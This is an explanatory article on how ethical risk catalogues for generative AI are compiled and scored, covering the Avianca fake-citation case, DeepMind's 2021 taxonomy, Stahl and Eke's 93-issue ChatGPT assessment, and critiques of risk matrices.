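# Ethical risk catalogues for generative AI and how they are compiled

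## What an ethical risk catalogue is and what it is used for

An ethical risk catalogue is an organised list of the harms that a technology has caused or may cause, often together with the moral questions it raises. Catalogues for generative AI cover systems such as ChatGPT, which learn patterns from human-made text, images or sound and produce similar new material. Some catalogues fit on one page of a company's research paper, while others are databases with more than a thousand entries. Many include ratings, and a few list benefits as well as harms. Philosophers, computer scientists, companies and government agencies have compiled these catalogues since the early 2020s, using methods that range from working through ethical theory to collecting news reports.

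### The basic terms

A court case can introduce the vocabulary of risk catalogues. In 2022 a passenger named Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury he blamed on a metal serving cart. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and it supplied decisions that no court had issued. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real appeal judges as its panel and had the docket number of a different case. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without looking up the precedents. When Avianca reported that it could not find the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them for another two months. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith.

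A harm is a damaging effect on people, institutions, animals or the environment that has already occurred. Castel began his order with a list of harms, including the time and money Avianca had spent exposing the deception and the time the court had lost for other work. A risk is a harm that may occur, and its size depends on its likelihood and severity. Some items on Castel's list are risks, such as the possibility that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it was real. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, following the OECD, but note that some writers use the two words interchangeably. This causes confusion because it mixes evidence of what has happened with judgements about what could happen.

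Avianca and the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions ChatGPT generated are affected third parties, meaning people or organizations harmed by an AI system they did not choose to use.

A benefit is a good effect, actual or possible. Schwartz used ChatGPT because his firm's research subscription gave him poor access to federal cases. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that people who represent themselves in court often use the same tools because they cannot get a lawyer. People disagree about whether such benefits can be weighed against the harms in a single total.

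An ethical issue is a question of right or wrong that a technology raises, whether or not a specific harm follows. If Schwartz had checked *Varghese* the same afternoon and thrown it away, there would have been no harm to record, but there would still be a question about whether the person who asked for a false statement or the company that supplies the tool is responsible for it. For court filings, Castel held the lawyers responsible under existing rules that require them to ensure their filings are accurate.

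The ethical theory behind a list partly determines which issues its compiler notices, and three theories recur. Consequentialism judges an act by its results for everyone it affects. Deontology judges it by duties and rights, so a lawyer who vouches for cases he has not read does wrong even if they turn out to be real. Virtue ethics judges it by character, or by what an honest or careful person would do. Castel listed effects, but he based the sanctions on bad faith and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted early on what they had done, so his reasoning does not fit neatly under any one theory.

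A catalogue is a list of risks, and a taxonomy is the set of categories used to sort them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) has a taxonomy that places an invented legal precedent under "misinformation harms". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this "confabulation", one of 12 risks in its 2024 profile for generative AI, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

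Coding means reading texts or reports and assigning each relevant passage or case to a category, and competent coders can disagree. Rao and colleagues give the example of an entry about AI-generated content that spreads false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. Human coders had put it under discrimination, while a language model put it under misinformation. Neither was clearly wrong, since the entry lists three harms.

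### What an entry can record

The simplest entries only name a risk. More detailed ones have fields, usually starting with the cause. Rao and colleagues describe a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it was caused before or after the system's release. The Avianca case is hard to classify this way because ChatGPT produced the fake decisions without anyone intending it, and two people then defended them in bad faith.

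Other fields cover who is harmed, in what setting, how likely the harm is and how severe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues add a field for who is responsible for dealing with the risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also explain that the setting matters because the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. For example, an invented court case harms nobody when it appears in a short story.

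Few real records fill every field. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists court decisions about material that generative AI made up. Its entry for the Avianca case gives the party who used AI (a lawyer), the tool (ChatGPT), the type of error, the number of non-existent decisions (at least six) and the penalty ($5,000). The database has no column for what the episode cost Avianca, so readers have to look elsewhere to rate its severity for the affected third party.

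Likelihood is even harder to estimate. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), the database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, and the quarterly count had fallen from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered. He may well be right, but calculating a likelihood requires the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which the database doesn't include. It also misses every fake citation that no court noticed. Even with complete data, a single figure for all users would be misleading, because most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, as Hicks reports.

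Likelihood and severity are not always independent. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on the better model and stop checking its answers. If so, an improvement that makes errors less likely can make the remaining ones more severe.

Nobody can rate an entry that reads simply "bias", because the word means one thing in statistics and another in social research, where it also covers very different effects. Weidinger and colleagues separate allocational harm, where a group loses resources or opportunities, from representational harm, where a system demeans or stereotypes it. Their example of allocational harm is a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's"; the company could not fix it and dropped the project. For representational harm, they cite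 tests in which the language model GPT-3 likened "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases. Models also work less well in languages such as Javanese, which has more than 80 million speakers but little suitable training data. A rater asked to score the likelihood of "bias" from one to five would have to pick one of these situations, and the next rater might pick another, so their average would not measure the likelihood of either. If the entry read "A hiring tool ranks women's applications lower, and they lose interviews", both raters would be judging the same situation.

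### The DeepMind taxonomy of 2021

Between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, Weidinger and 22 co-authors, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, wrote a list of 21 risks in six areas. Many later lists build on it.

| Area | How the risks arise | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups |
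| Information hazards | The model gives out true information that is private or dangerous | Leaking private information; correctly inferring private information; revealing other sensitive information |
| Misinformation harms | The model assigns high probability to false or poor statements | False or misleading information; material harm from it, for example in medicine or law; users led into unethical or illegal acts |
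| Malicious uses | People use the model to do harm on purpose | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and scams; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Users hold conversations with the system | Overreliance on systems that seem human; exploitation of users' trust; stereotypes in an assistant's apparent gender or ethnicity |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications favour some groups over others | Environmental costs; inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative work; unequal access to the benefits |

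The paper describes a mechanism for each risk. Its account of misinformation fits the Avianca case well, although it was written before ChatGPT existed. A language model estimates which words are likely to follow others, and a likely sentence need not be true. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". An invented precedent recombines text in the same way, attaching real judges' names and a correct citation format to a lawsuit that never took place. The paper does anticipate false legal advice, but it treats the user as the victim, someone who breaks the law or loses money after a wrong answer, and does not describe a lawyer passing the answer on to a court.

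The taxonomy is now dated. Its evidence came from models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the paper describes it as a snapshot that others would have to update. The taxonomy labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and all four malicious uses were labelled anticipated. Rao and colleagues later examined incident reports up to January 2025 and found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share.

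It also gave no detailed account of how the risks were found. One short passage names the sources: fields such as AI ethics, linguistics, and race and gender studies, news reports, the work of civil society groups, and the authors' own experience. The conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), gives slightly more detail. DeepMind researchers first held workshops to think of observed and possible risks, then reviewed the literature to fill gaps. Starting with what one developer's staff could think of is reasonable, but it gives little reason to call the list complete.

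The paper explicitly excludes benefits, the working conditions of people who label training data, systems that combine text with images, and any risk that depends on capabilities several years away. Later compilers who adopted the six areas had to fill such gaps. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of published risks, added a seventh category for failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves.

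### Who uses catalogues

Developers use ethical risk catalogues to decide what to test and what to fix. When DeepMind (2021) announced its taxonomy of 21 risks, it explained that knowing how a model can fail helps direct research on remedies. Benchmarks existed for only some of the risks at that time, so the list also showed which tests were missing.

A catalogue is more useful when it separates harms that look alike but have different causes. A chatbot might reveal a private fact by leaking it from its training data or by guessing it correctly from other clues. The difference matters little to the person concerned, but the developer has to address each cause separately. Cleaning the training data helps against the leak but not against the guess, which may call for limits on what the model will infer. A broad catalogue also helps developers avoid remedies that reduce one risk but worsen another.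 Weidinger and colleagues, for example, cite methods for reducing toxic speech that turned out to bias models against marginalised groups.

Organisations that buy or deploy AI cannot deal with every risk at once. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide developed over 18 months with more than 240 organisations, covers harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the planet. As Saeri and colleagues summarise the framework, organisations must triage because their resources are finite and risks differ in severity. Under ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, they would weight each impact by its likelihood and allocate effort in proportion to the expected harm. A law firm might give invented citations a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 2, each out of 5, and a leak of client files a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5. The products are 8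 and 5, so the citations come first, though a partner at the firm might not accept that ranking. The method also requires each catalogue entry to be narrow enough to have a single likelihood and a single severity.

Legislators and regulators face the same choice for a whole society. In June 2026 Saeri and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which risks governments should put first, and offered their expert ratings as a guide. Law can also shape the lists. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk, and Rao and colleagues describe a tool, ExploreGen, that generates possible uses of AI with a language model and assigns each a level under the Act. In the United States, the White House used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023).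 Misinformation is one of the six areas in the DeepMind taxonomy. Governments can evidently remove a risk from an official document for political reasons, without new evidence about its likelihood or severity.

### The problem of scope

Compilers must also decide what counts as a risk of generative AI in particular. Courts dealt with dishonest filings long before chatbots existed, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that several of their 21 risks are neither new nor exclusive to language models. Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that if the field is defined too broadly, it merges with the ethics of AI or of technology in general, where fairness, responsibility and transparency are already familiar topics, but if it is defined too narrowly, it breaks up into unconnected case studies of chatbots or "griefbots".

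Klenk looks for one ethically important feature that generative systems share and other software lacks. He proposes that they invite users to experience their output as if a person had meant it, even when the users know that no person did. On this view, privacy, bias, responsibility and exploitation are older concerns that generative AI can make worse or sometimes better. The issues specific to it are authorship and credit, quasi-social relationships with machines, and new forms of persuasion and manipulation.

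The proposal works well for a chatbot that someone treats as a friend, but less well for the Avianca case. Schwartz believed that real judges had written the fake opinions, but he did not treat ChatGPT as a person. He told the court that he assumed it was "finding that case somewhere", as a search engine would. He misunderstood what kind of tool he was using, and a list limited to human-like interaction could easily miss that mistake.

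NIST's profile uses a looser test, which includes risks that are unique to generative AI or that generative AI makes worse. This covers invented citations and many risks that a stricter compiler would leave to general technology ethics. The choice of test also affects whether a catalogue covers environmental damage. Weidinger and colleagues include it, while Klenk sets sustainability aside for separate treatment. A catalogue may therefore be longer because it defines its subject more widely, not because the technology is more dangerous.

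## Lists derived from ethical theory, and how their entries are scored

One way to compile a catalogue is to start with things people already value, such as privacy, health or fair treatment, and ask how a new technology might affect each of them. Compilers can do this before the technology has hurt anyone. Stahl and Eke (2023) used this approach in *The ethics of ChatGPT*, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, and scored each issue on their list separately for benefit and harm.

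Bernd Stahl and Damian Eke, who study the ethics of computing at the University of Nottingham and De Montfort University, thought the debate about ChatGPT was narrow and one-sided. Journalists and academics wrote mostly about authorship, such as whether students would hand in essays they had not written, and seldom about benefits. Stahl and Eke searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for "ethics AND ChatGPT" and got 25 results. They wanted a more systematic analysis, so they used three methods that researchers, including Stahl, had developed in the early 2010s for emerging technologies.

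### Three methods for assessing a technology early

The methods all address the same difficulty. Developers can change a technology easily while it is new, but nobody knows yet how people will use it. By the time its effects are clear, it is much harder to change.

*Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey, 2012) describes two ways to deal with this. Ethicists can limit themselves to issues that will arise however the technology is developed, as nuclear power was bound to produce radioactive waste. They can also forecast particular devices and uses, which identifies many more issues but makes some of the work speculative. Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, prefers forecasting and built his method, Anticipatory Technology Ethics (ATE), around it.

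An ethicist using ATE works at three levels. At the technology level, the ethicist asks engineers about the basic techniques. At the artifact level, the ethicist examines a kind of product, such as a smartphone that stores its owner's location. At the application level, the ethicist examines a particular use by particular people. Brey gives the example of a device that makes decisions for its users but asks for their consent first, which is fine for most adults but doesn't protect a young child. The Avianca case also belongs at the application level, because the trouble came from a lawyer using a chatbot to search for precedents.

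The ethicist then compares these descriptions with a checklist of values that are, in Brey's words, "widely accepted in society and in ethics". Its four headings are harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. To use an entry, the ethicist first spells out what would have to be true for people to enjoy the value. Information privacy, for example, requires that people can control who sees facts about them, so the ethicist asks whether a system is likely to leave them that control. Afterwards, the ethicist evaluates how important each issue is, how likely it is to matter in society, and which other values it conflicts with.

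Ethical theory shapes this list only loosely, and its entries could not be deduced from Kant or Mill. The heading on harms fits consequentialism and the one on rights fits deontology, while virtue appears once, in a long entry on well-being that also mentions friendship and trust. Brey also warns that any checklist is incomplete. Most have no entry that covers whether advanced robots should have rights, for instance, so he tells ethicists to also search the literature and examine each product afresh.

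Wright (2010), in *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology*, took the headings for his Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA) from the four principles that Beauchamp and Childress set out for medical ethics: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. He added a section on privacy and data protection, and used the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as a baseline for choosing values.

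Wright, a consultant, wrote his framework for people running a specific project, and most of it consists of questions for them to answer. Under "accessibility" he asks whether using a service requires computer knowledge that some people lack. Under "informed consent" he asks whether people must agree to get a service that has no alternative. Such questions turn an abstract word into something a project manager can check. Wright wanted managers to answer them together with the people the project would affect. His opening example is Google Buzz, a social network launched in February 2010. Google automatically linked Gmail users to the people they emailed, who could include their doctors or lovers, and had to change the service within days. Wright thinks an assessment might have prevented the problem. He calls his issues and questions "indicative, rather than comprehensive".

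ETICA, short for Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications, was a European research project that presented its recommendations at the European Parliament in March 2011. Its researchers used government and research publications to pick technologies that might matter within 10 to 15 years, then collected the ethical issues that scholars had already raised about each one. They grouped the issues into categories only after collecting them. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research results website, lists 11 technologies, including artificial intelligence, robotics and cloud computing, although Stahl and Eke say there were 10. ETICA also has guiding questions for its issues.

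ETICA's researchers relied on published work, so they could find only issues that someone had already written about. They found almost none for quantum computing and bioelectronics, but this is not evidence that either is harmless, because there was almost no ethical literature on them. The consortium accepted that any of its predictions might be wrong and that it might have missed the most important issues altogether. It recommended checklists as a starting point for reflection, "not an end in themselves".

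Brey could not see how participants in Wright's EIA would know enough about future uses to answer the questions, and he thought the method worked better for a concrete project than for a technology whose uses were still uncertain. He considered ETICA possibly the most promising method so far and borrowed its stages, but objected that its main sources on ethical issues were not studies of the future.

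Stahl and Eke take the methods' citations of one another as a sign that combining them is legitimate. That is fair, but the citations also mean the lists are not independent. When "privacy" appears in all three, the agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate discoveries would be, because the three groups of scholars read the same literature.

### From three lists to 93 issues

Stahl and Eke flattened the three lists into one, keeping a category heading only if it added something that the entries beneath it didn't cover. They also attached the guiding questions from EIA and ETICA as comments, so that raters could look up what an entry meant.

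The merged list was about ten years old, and its compilers had not written it specifically for AI, so Stahl and Eke added a set of AI issues. Philosophers, standards bodies and legislators had all published their own sets, and none was standard. Stahl and Eke chose one that a group of academics had compiled for the European Parliament in 2020, because it aimed to cover broadly what would interest the Parliament and, by implication, European citizens.

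| List | How the compilers chose the entries | Number of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETICA | From literature on emerging technologies | 15 | Digital divides; surveillance; role of humans |
| EIA | From principles of medical ethics, plus privacy and data protection | 25 | Informed consent; universal service; data quality |
| ATE | From values widely accepted in society and ethics | 34 | Bodily privacy; animal welfare; intergenerational justice |
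| European Parliament | From academics' work on AI | 19 | Labour market; bias; tort law |

The total is 93 issues, which Stahl and Eke describe as partly overlapping. The overlap is considerable, with autonomy appearing three times under that name alone, informed consent appearing twice, and nine entries containing the word "privacy". A few entries are hard to read as issues. "Why trust is important", from the Parliament's list, looks more like a chapter title than an issue whose likelihood could be scored, and another entry, "Ways AI could help the planet", can hardly be scored for harm.

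All four lists are also European, while ChatGPT has users around the world. Brey suggests compilers could write separate checklists for European, Asian, conservative or Christian values. Such lists might well differ from this one, for example in how fully they cover family or religious duty.

More surprisingly, the merged list has no entry for false or misleading information, unlike the DeepMind taxonomy. "Data quality" comes closest, but in Wright's framework it means the accuracy of an organisation's records about a person. An ethicist could file the invented precedents in the Avianca case under "responsibility and accountability" or "supportive of vital social institutions and structures", but someone working down the list might never think of them. Brey's warning about issues specific to one technology applies here, because compilers who began with values in the early 2010s had no reason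 to imagine a machine that writes fluent falsehoods.

Stahl and Eke do discuss fabricated answers, though as an open question after the ratings. They compared their issues with DeepMind's 21 risks, with several papers on ChatGPT, and with the dangerous requests that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse, such as advice on weapons or money laundering. They concluded that the issues OpenAI was addressing were all "part of or implied in" their list, and took this as confirmation that their analysis was valid. This is weak confirmation, because a list that includes "harms to society" and "safety" implies almost any harm and would have passed the same test whatever OpenAI had published.

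### How Stahl and Eke scored each issue

For each issue, Stahl and Eke wrote a short narrative about how ChatGPT might affect it, for better and for worse. They then rated the likelihood and severity of both the good effect and the bad effect as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). For the good effect, severity means the size of the benefit. They multiplied likelihood by severity to give each issue two impact scores, one for benefit and one for harm, each between 1 and 9.

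ChatGPT has a practically unlimited number of possible uses, so Stahl and Eke considered only the immediate consequences of its main capabilities, namely producing text that readers struggle to recognise as machine-made, learning, and conversing fluently. They assumed, for instance, that it could hold a telephone conversation with someone who did not realise they were talking to a machine. A company could use that for marketing, and a fraudster could use it to trick people into giving away information. Stahl and Eke reasoned from general features of the product and did not carry out the forecasting with outside experts that Brey recommends.

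A rater who first writes a narrative describing the situation a word like "bias" refers to gives other people something definite to dispute. Stahl and Eke put their whole spreadsheet online for this purpose, including the narratives. They also consulted ChatGPT during the writing, used some of its suggestions, and published those conversations.

Their likelihood rating refers to the chance that an effect occurs, whereas ETICA's technology assessors had estimated the likelihood that a technology would lead to controversy. These can differ, because people may argue for years about a harm that never happens or ignore one that does.

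The example below illustrates the scoring of digital divides, the gaps between people who can get and use digital technology and those who cannot. The harm score of 9 matches Stahl and Eke's result, but the benefit ratings are only illustrative.

A rater could start from questions in Wright's framework. Will the service be available to everyone? Will anyone train people who have no computer skills? Does it cost some groups more than others? For the benefit, the rater might consider a tenant who writes the local language badly and uses ChatGPT to draft a complaint to the landlord. This is plausible, but the tenant needs an internet connection and has to know that they can complain. The rater gives the benefit a likelihood of 2 and a size of 2, for a score of 4.

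To score the harm, the rater can follow Stahl and Eke's reasoning. They accept that ChatGPT could help disadvantaged people gain a voice, but based on earlier digital technologies, they expect the largest gains to go to big companies with money to invest and to individuals with the education and income to take advantage of it. Multiplying a likelihood of 3 by a severity of 3 gives a score of 9.

A single judgement can change the outcome. If another rater agrees on everything else but rates the severity of digital divides as medium, the harm score falls from 9 to 6, and digital divides drop off the list of top harms.

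### The issues with the highest scores

Eleven issues received the maximum benefit score: health, the labour market, the financial system, sustainability, animal welfare, beneficence, people's ability to think for themselves, vital social institutions, the role of humans, perceptions of technology, and "collective human identity and the good life". Stahl and Eke call the group "very eclectic". They explain that most of these are large matters that require many people to cooperate, and cooperation depends on communication. ChatGPT can translate between the vocabularies of different groups, such as doctors and patients, so it could help with all of them.

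That may be true, but the wording of the entries probably contributes too. A broad entry covers many possible effects, at least one of which is likely to be both large and probable. It is much easier to think of a big benefit for "the role of humans" than for "purpose specification". Stahl and Eke nearly admit this when they observe that such concepts leave the analyst much room for interpretation.

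Readers who see only the list can also misunderstand it, for example by assuming that "sustainability" is mainly about the environment. The entry comes from Wright, who mainly meant that a project can continue because it earns enough money or has secure funding, although he included natural resources too. Stahl and Eke do say that readers should consult the original definitions.

The reasoning for health is easy to follow, since they had in mind remote consultations, support for doctors' decisions and monitoring of disease outbreaks. For animal welfare, the article itself contains only the remark that ChatGPT could promote animal rights. That is thin support for giving it the same rating as health, high likelihood and high benefit.

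Thirty issues received the maximum harm score. Stahl and Eke sorted them into four groups:

- Social justice and rights, including digital divides, social exclusion and damage to a shared idea of fairness.
- Individual needs, including safety, autonomy and informed consent.
- Culture and identity.
- Environmental impacts.

They add that other groupings would be possible and that some issues fit more than one.

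Responsibility and accountability were among the concerns they stressed most. They also saw a possible benefit here, since a tool that explains complicated situations could make it easier to hold people to account. But they thought it much more likely that powerful organisations would use generated text to confuse public debate and escape blame. They reasoned the same way about social solidarity, bias and justice between generations, where they found good outcomes conceivable but thought bad ones more likely, given experience with other digital technologies.

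The totals of thirty top harms and eleven top benefits depend partly on how the list was compiled, so they don't show that ChatGPT does about three times as much harm as good. The list counts some concerns two or three times, so a rater who worries about autonomy can add three top harms with one judgement. The totals also depend on how finely each compiler divided a subject. Wright split data protection into many entries, and a compiler with an equally detailed interest in medicine or education could have added a dozen entries under which benefits might appear. Stahl and Eke also subtracted the harm score from the benefit score to give each issue a net score.

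### Problems with multiplying the ratings

There are nine ways to combine two ratings from 1 to 3, but they produce only six different scores.

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

No issue can score 5, 7 or 8, and a likely minor harm (3 × 1) gets the same score as an unlikely grave one (1 × 3). Suppose chatbots make most job applications sound alike and, very rarely, give fatal medical advice. Both harms could score 3, but few people would call them equal, and a company would need quite different measures to deal with each.

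The tie reflects a more basic problem. Multiplying the ratings treats the distances between levels as known, but the ratings are ordinal, which means they only put the levels in order. A harm with a severity of 3 could be three times as bad as a harm with a severity of 1, or a thousand times as bad.

The ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers. On Stahl and Eke's scale, an issue with medium likelihood and medium severity scores 2 × 2 = 4, and ranks above an issue with high likelihood and low severity, which scores 3 × 1 = 3. If the levels were numbered 1, 2 and 5 instead, their order would be the same, but the issues would score 4 and 5, and the second would rank higher.

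In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of this kind of scoring. A risk matrix, used by armies, construction firms and many other organisations, is a table that converts frequency and severity ratings into a priority level. Cox found that the resulting ranking often does not reflect a real underlying quantity, although people widely believe that it does, according to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers.

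One of his complaints is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%, and it can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. Stahl and Eke's results have this weakness. Their scores do not rank any of the 435 pairs among the 30 top harms, so they would not help a city decide whether to worry more about safety or about informed consent.

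Cox also showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. The problem is worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more likely harms tend to be milder. He writes that matrices can then be "worse than useless", because they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

A small example shows how that can happen. Likelihood is a probability from 0 to 1, and severity is a share of the worst possible loss, also from 0 to 1. Each is rated 1 if it is at most a third, 2 if it is above a third but at most two thirds, and 3 if it is higher. Among harms whose likelihood and severity add up to 0.6, one with 0.3 for each scores 1 × 1 = 1 and has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Another, with a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 0.1, scores 2 × 1 = 2, but its expected loss is only 0.05. Whenever two harms in this group have different scores, the one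 with the higher score has the lower expected loss. Using the scores to pick the worse of the two would therefore be wrong every time, while tossing a coin would be right about half the time.

The worst accidents are often rare in practice because people take the most care to prevent them. Stahl and Eke's harm ratings do not follow this pattern, since almost a third of their issues rate high on both severity and likelihood.

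The objection to multiplication has little effect on Stahl and Eke's main results. An issue scores 9 only if both ratings are high, so it would rank highest with any labels that kept the levels in order. Stahl and Eke would have found the same 11 benefits and 30 harms by listing every issue to which they gave two high ratings. The objection does apply to the middle of the range, where 3, 4 and 6 have no firm meaning, and to anything calculated from those scores.

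Cox's point about subjective inputs is more damaging. He argues that nobody can objectively classify the severity of uncertain consequences, and that two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Even if a score of 9 holds up under any labelling, it may reflect only two people's judgement that "high" was the right word.

Cox also argues that organisations cannot use the categories to allocate resources effectively, partly because a score contains no information about remedies. A harm that scores 6 and has a cheap fix may deserve money before a harm that scores 9 and has none.

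*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox's work. It recommends replacing ordinal ratings with estimates of real quantities, using ranges and probability distributions to show the uncertainty. This could work for a narrow risk. A law firm could estimate that between 1 and 5 of every 1,000 AI-assisted filings will contain an invented case, and that each will cost between $5,000 and $50,000. But most of the 93 issues, such as "social solidarity" and "the role of humans", have no obvious unit. To quantify them, a compiler would first have to break them down into specific events, which might lose some of what makes them ethical issues.

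### The case for scoring anyway

Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management for practitioners, defends risk matrices. He argues that they promote discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and that they keep workshops on track and direct decision-makers to the most important risks. He concedes that matrices can mislead when their users are inexperienced or biased, or have an agenda. In a separate reply to the critics, he accepts most of their findings but thinks they studied the tool in isolation. He compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how patients take the drug.

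Stahl and Eke defend their scores in a similar way. They describe the numbers as their own interpretations rather than objective truths, and use them to pick out topics that deserve attention. They most valued the better understanding they gained by going through the issues one by one. A three-point scale seems adequate for deciding what to discuss first, and a finer one would suggest a precision that nobody has.

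But the defence is limited here, because Talbot has in mind a room full of people who discover that they disagree. Stahl and Eke's discussion involved two people, and readers mostly see its results. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, raises a different objection in its advice on risk matrices. It suggests that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping out how an accident could happen and checking the safeguards against it. By that standard, the narratives in Stahl and Eke's spreadsheet are more useful than the scores beside them.

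### Two raters with similar backgrounds

Stahl and Eke rated all 93 issues themselves and reviewed each other's work for consistency and plausibility. This review can catch slips and gaps in the reasoning, but it does not show how far two people would agree if each rated the whole list independently. A reviewer who has already read a colleague's argument is also likely to find the rating reasonable. With two independent sets of ratings, readers could have seen which scores depended on the rater.

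The raters also had much in common. Both specialise in computer ethics, and Stahl had helped develop one of the methods whose list they used. They call their analysis "somewhat idiosyncratic", accept that others following the same steps could plausibly reach different results, and expect that involving more people would change the balance of benefits and risks. They would welcome disagreement from other researchers, because they aimed to encourage public debate.

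The three older methods included safeguards against this narrowness. Wright wanted the people affected to take part. Brey wanted engineers, historians, sociologists and forecasters to help predict future uses. In ETICA, separate teams assessed the technologies from the perspectives of law, gender studies, European ethics institutions and technology assessment. Stahl and Eke adopted the checklists but not most of these procedures, because they already knew which technology they wanted to study and needed only a way to find issues. Their study still relies mainly on checklists, which Wright, Brey and the ETICA researchers had all described as incomplete or as only a starting point.

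The merged list still has advantages. It made the raters consider matters largely absent from the news about ChatGPT in early 2023, such as justice between generations and the interests of animals. It also made them look for both a benefit and a harm under every heading, including headings where most commentators saw only one.

### Assumptions that have dated

Stahl and Eke assumed that ChatGPT would be free for everyone, as it was at first, but they already doubted this because OpenAI had begun to sell a better version for $20 a month. By 2026 the assumption clearly fails for the most capable systems. Companies still offer free chatbots, but they charge for stronger models, restrict some to approved customers and do not release others at all. In the digital divides example, a tenant who can use only a weaker chatbot gets less help with the complaint, so a rater might reduce the benefit score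 from 4 to 2. Stahl and Eke foresaw the general pattern, warning that companies seeking profit would favour profitable uses and that the benefits for poorly served communities would suffer.

A change in price can therefore alter an ethical score even if the software stays the same. Stahl's later *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT* (2025) treats ethical issues as affordances, meaning things a technology makes possible for people, within a wider AI ecosystem. On this view, asking how ChatGPT as such affects inequality makes little sense, because the answer depends on who owns it, who can afford it and what rules apply.

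Stahl and Eke also based their 2023 ratings on a product that OpenAI hosted centrally and people used through the web. They thought central hosting might help the company trace and stop illegal uses, and that stand-alone systems would create more opportunities for crime. Capable models that anyone can download are now common, and their developers cannot see what a fraudster does with a private copy. A rater today would therefore have reason to rate harms such as scams as more likely.

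ChatGPT worked only with text when they began. They were right to expect that it would gain a voice and to assume that its output would be hard to tell from a person's. But generative systems now also produce realistic images and video, which lead to harms that a rater thinking about text would not have pictured, such as faked photographs of real people.

The biggest change is that by 2026 many models work as agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, such as running software, changing files or sending messages. Stahl and Eke judged that the benefits for health and animals would probably outweigh the harms, partly because a language system does not act on the world as directly as a robot does. In 2023 a person usually had to act on ChatGPT's answer before it had any consequence, and could check it first, although Schwartz did not. An agent's error in a hospital's records or a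 farm's feeding system could do damage before anyone reads it, so a new rater could not simply copy the low harm ratings for health and animals.

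## Lists assembled from research papers, laws and company policies

Stahl and Eke started with values and worked towards possible harms, but most compilers start with existing research papers, laws or company policies. They note each risk they find and sort the results. A catalogue made this way draws on the work of far more people than one made by two raters, but it also reflects whatever those people repeated, exaggerated or left out.

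### From search results to a list

Hagendorff, who studies AI ethics at the University of Stuttgart, carried out a scoping review for *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024). A scoping review maps what people have written about a subject without trying to settle their disputes. The paper describes his steps in enough detail for readers to follow them.

He first searched Google Scholar, a preprint server and a database of philosophy papers for 29 combinations of keywords, such as "ethic* AND ChatGPT", and kept the first 25 results each time. He also gave five requests to Elicit, an AI tool that finds papers, and kept the first 50 results for each. These searches produced 1,674 results, and removing duplicate titles left 1,120 documents.

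Hagendorff then screened the titles and abstracts. A paper had to be in English and discuss the ethics of generative AI for at least several paragraphs. He excluded purely technical work, books, policy papers and surveys of people's opinions. This left 162 papers. He found 14 more overview papers in their reference lists and another three by watching for new publications until January 2024, for a total of 179.

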